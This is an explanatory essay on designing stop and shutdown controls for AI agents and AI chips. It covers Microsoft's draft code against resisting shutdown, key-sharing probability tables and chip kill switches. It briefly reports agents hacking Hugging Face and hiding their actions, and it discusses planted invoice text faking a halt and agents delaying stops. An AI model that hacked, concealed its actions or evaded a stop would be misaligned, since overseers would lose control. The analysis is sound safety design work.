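In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for the models it builds itself. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the code would require the models never to resist correction or shutdown, and to communicate in ways people can understand. They would also have to treat any breach of the code as a failure, a rule meant to deter them from going to dangerous lengths to finish a task. Microsoft invited six weeks of public comment and said it would then use the code in training. Anthropic similarly instructs Claude not to undermine the ability of the people it works for to correct or shut down their AI systems.

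A rule against resisting shutdown also needs to specify who can order one. If the building firm's administrator cuts off the agent's access to the bank, the agent shouldn't look for another way in. But if an invoice contains a sentence announcing an emergency halt, the agent can tell the bookkeeper about it and keep working. Training the agent to stop in both cases would give attackers a simple way to sabotage the firm, much like planting text that causes refusals.

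In an essay the following month, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put more weight on controls outside the model. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thinks an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model during a task. Nadella wants companies to treat advanced models as insider risks, like employees with access to important systems who can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control.

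An outside switch works without the model's agreement. The firm's software can withdraw the agent's bank login, and it can safely check a signature first, which the model can't. But the word "authorised" doesn't specify who may press the switch or how they prove who they are, so each company has to decide. Nadella also asks for prompt disclosure of failures and tamper-proof records of what models do. Similar records of stop commands would help a company find out who sent a false one.

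The training is still needed alongside outside switches, because a capable enough model might get around them. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists "loss of control" among the risks the company tracks, and defines it to include a deployed model that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters that an attack in July was "a warning shot". In that attack, roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to hide what they had done.

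Stopping 700 agents one at a time could take hours. A single control over all of them, such as the power to cancel their shared logins, would be much faster. It would also be a better target for a saboteur, who could use it to stop every agent the company runs.

### Three people with keys

A company can share the power to stop a system among several people. In an invented example, three people each hold a key, such as a passkey on a phone. In an emergency, the company can reach each person with probability 0.9. A thief has stolen each key with probability 0.01. All these events are independent.

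If any one of the three keys is enough to stop the system, the stop fails only when all three keyholders are out of reach, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But a thief also needs only one key, and the probability that at least one has been stolen is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%.

If stopping the system requires two keys, the company can still stop it when exactly two holders are reachable (3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 24.3%) or when all three are (0.9³, or 72.9%). The table compares the possible rules.

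| Keys needed | Chance the company can stop the system | Chance a thief can stop it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 2.97% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.0001% |

Requiring a second key makes theft about 100 times less useful and reduces reliability by 2.7 percentage points. Requiring the third reduces reliability by another 24.3 points to remove a risk that was already about one in 3,400. It also gives each key holder a veto, so an attacker who wanted the system to keep running could bribe one of them or just prevent one from answering the phone.

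To choose between one key and two, the company has to compare the cost of a false stop, S, with the cost of failing to stop in a real emergency, F. Let q be the chance of an emergency over the same period as the 1% chance of theft, and assume that a thief always uses a stolen key. The second key adds 2.7 points to the chance that a real stop fails and takes 2.94 points off the chance of a false one. One key is therefore better if

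q × 2.7% × F > 2.94% × S.

If the chance of an emergency is 1%, one key is the better rule when failing to stop the agent would cost more than about 109 times as much as a false stop. That threshold is about $54,000 if a false stop costs the building firm $500, and about $22 million if it costs $200,000.

A company can also measure the 0.9 in the example. It could run unannounced drills, ringing the key holders at three in the morning and on public holidays, and count how many answer in time.

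### Keys that fail together

In practice, key holders are rarely independent. They may work in the same building, use the same phone network and log in through the same provider. One outage could cut off all three, and one break-in could expose all their keys.

Suppose there is a 5% chance of an outage that makes all three people unreachable, and a 0.5% chance of a breach that gives a thief all three keys. Each person is still reachable 90% of the time overall, and each key still has a 1% chance of theft, so checking each person and key separately would show no difference.

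| Keys needed | Chance the company can stop the system | Chance a thief can stop it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any one of three | 95.0% | 1.99% |
| Any two of three | 94.2% | 0.51% |
| All three | 80.8% | 0.50% |

With one key needed, the chance that a real stop fails has risen from 0.1% to 5%. With two needed, a thief is about 17 times more likely to succeed than before, and the third key now adds almost no protection against theft. A fourth or fifth key holder in the same building would do little about the outage. Giving one key to somebody in another city with a different phone network and login provider would help more.

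Sometimes the emergency itself makes all the key holders unreachable at once. If the agent that has gone wrong manages the firm's email and staff chat, the bookkeeper may be trying to reach the key holders through systems the agent can disrupt. An attacker who has taken over the agent could delete the warning or reply that everything is fine. The firm therefore needs channels the agent can't interfere with, both for reaching its key holders and for sending the stop command. It could start by keeping a printed list of their phone numbers.

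### A short pause and a long shutdown

A company can set different rules for different kinds of stop. At the building firm, a false 15-minute pause does little damage, but a false shutdown that lasts until an outside review could leave suppliers unpaid for weeks. By the calculation above, one key may be enough to pause the system, but a shutdown justifies requiring two.

The pause also makes it less dangerous to require two keys for the shutdown, because it stops the duplicate payments while the first key holder looks for a second. In the independent example, there is a 2.7% chance that the company can reach exactly one person, and the pause gives that person some time to find another.

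A thief with one key could keep the agent paused all day by pausing it repeatedly. The firm could limit each key to two pauses a day, totaling half an hour, and require a second key for anything beyond that.

The firm also has to decide what the agent does if a pause expires before anyone else responds. If the agent resumes normal work, it may start making the duplicate payments again, but if it stays off, one stolen key can cause the long shutdown that was supposed to require two keys. As a compromise, the firm could let the agent read invoices and prepare payments but not send any. Most of its work would continue, and the worst result of a false stop would be a queue of payments for the bookkeeper to release.

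Restarting should require at least as much proof as shutting down. Otherwise, someone profiting from the duplicate payments could undo the stop with a single stolen key. Factory machines follow a similar rule, under which releasing the stop button doesn't start the machine. Anthropic likewise treats requests that unlock something more strictly.

Even a well-authenticated stop can do harm if it comes at a bad moment. An agent that has sent a payment but not yet recorded it may send it again when it restarts. The software that stops the agent may therefore need to wait a few seconds for a safe point before cutting it off. That software should set the time limit, because an agent that chose its own safe point could keep delaying the stop.

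### Kill switches in AI chips

A similar dispute has developed in the US over the chips that run AI models. Some politicians want remote controls in them, mainly to prevent smuggling to China. In May 2025, Representative Bill Foster was preparing a bill to track advanced chips after their sale and to keep unlicensed ones from starting up. Senator Tom Cotton's narrower Chip Security Act, introduced that month, would require a way to verify where exported chips are, which by itself can't turn them off.

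China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, at the end of July 2025 to explain alleged security risks in a chip designed for the Chinese market. A few days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips have no kill switches and should not have them. He argued that such switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He pointed to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in access for the authorities that the US government promoted in 1993. Researchers found security flaws in it.

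Nvidia has a commercial reason to say this, since foreign customers may avoid chips that Washington can turn off. But Reber is right about the danger of one control over many machines. Suppose 100,000 chips each had a separate key with a 1% chance of theft. On average, thieves could stop about 1,000 of them. If one master key with the same risk controlled every chip, there would be a 99% chance that thieves could stop none and a 1% chance that they could stop all of them at once. Hospitals, banks and power companies that had moved to different AI providers for safety might all lose service at the same time because the providers used the same chips.

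A chip could accept only stop commands with valid signatures from two of three separate organisations. One stolen key would then be useless on its own. But a flaw in the part of the chip that checks signatures would be present in every copy, and the maker might be unable to repair it after the sale. Signatures also can't prevent misuse by the organisations that hold the keys. For example, a government could order them to sign commands that turn off another country's chips during a trade dispute.

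Reber distinguishes a government kill switch from the remote locks people already accept on their phones. The phone's owner controls the lock, whereas a government could use a kill switch without the owner's consent. This difference is real, but it also means that an owner-controlled switch can't prevent smuggling, because a smuggler won't turn off his own chips. The location-checking software Nvidia offered in December 2025 has the same limit, since customers choose whether to install it. It may help an honest company find stolen chips but can't force a dishonest one to reveal where its chips are.

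A smuggler could defeat a remote stop command by disconnecting the chips from the internet. To prevent this, each chip could be given a licence that expires unless the issuer renews it. The smuggler's chips would stop when their licences expired, but a hospital's chips would also stop if an attacker or an ordinary fault blocked the renewals. A one-month grace period would give the hospital a month to fix the problem, but it would also let the smuggler use the chips for another month.
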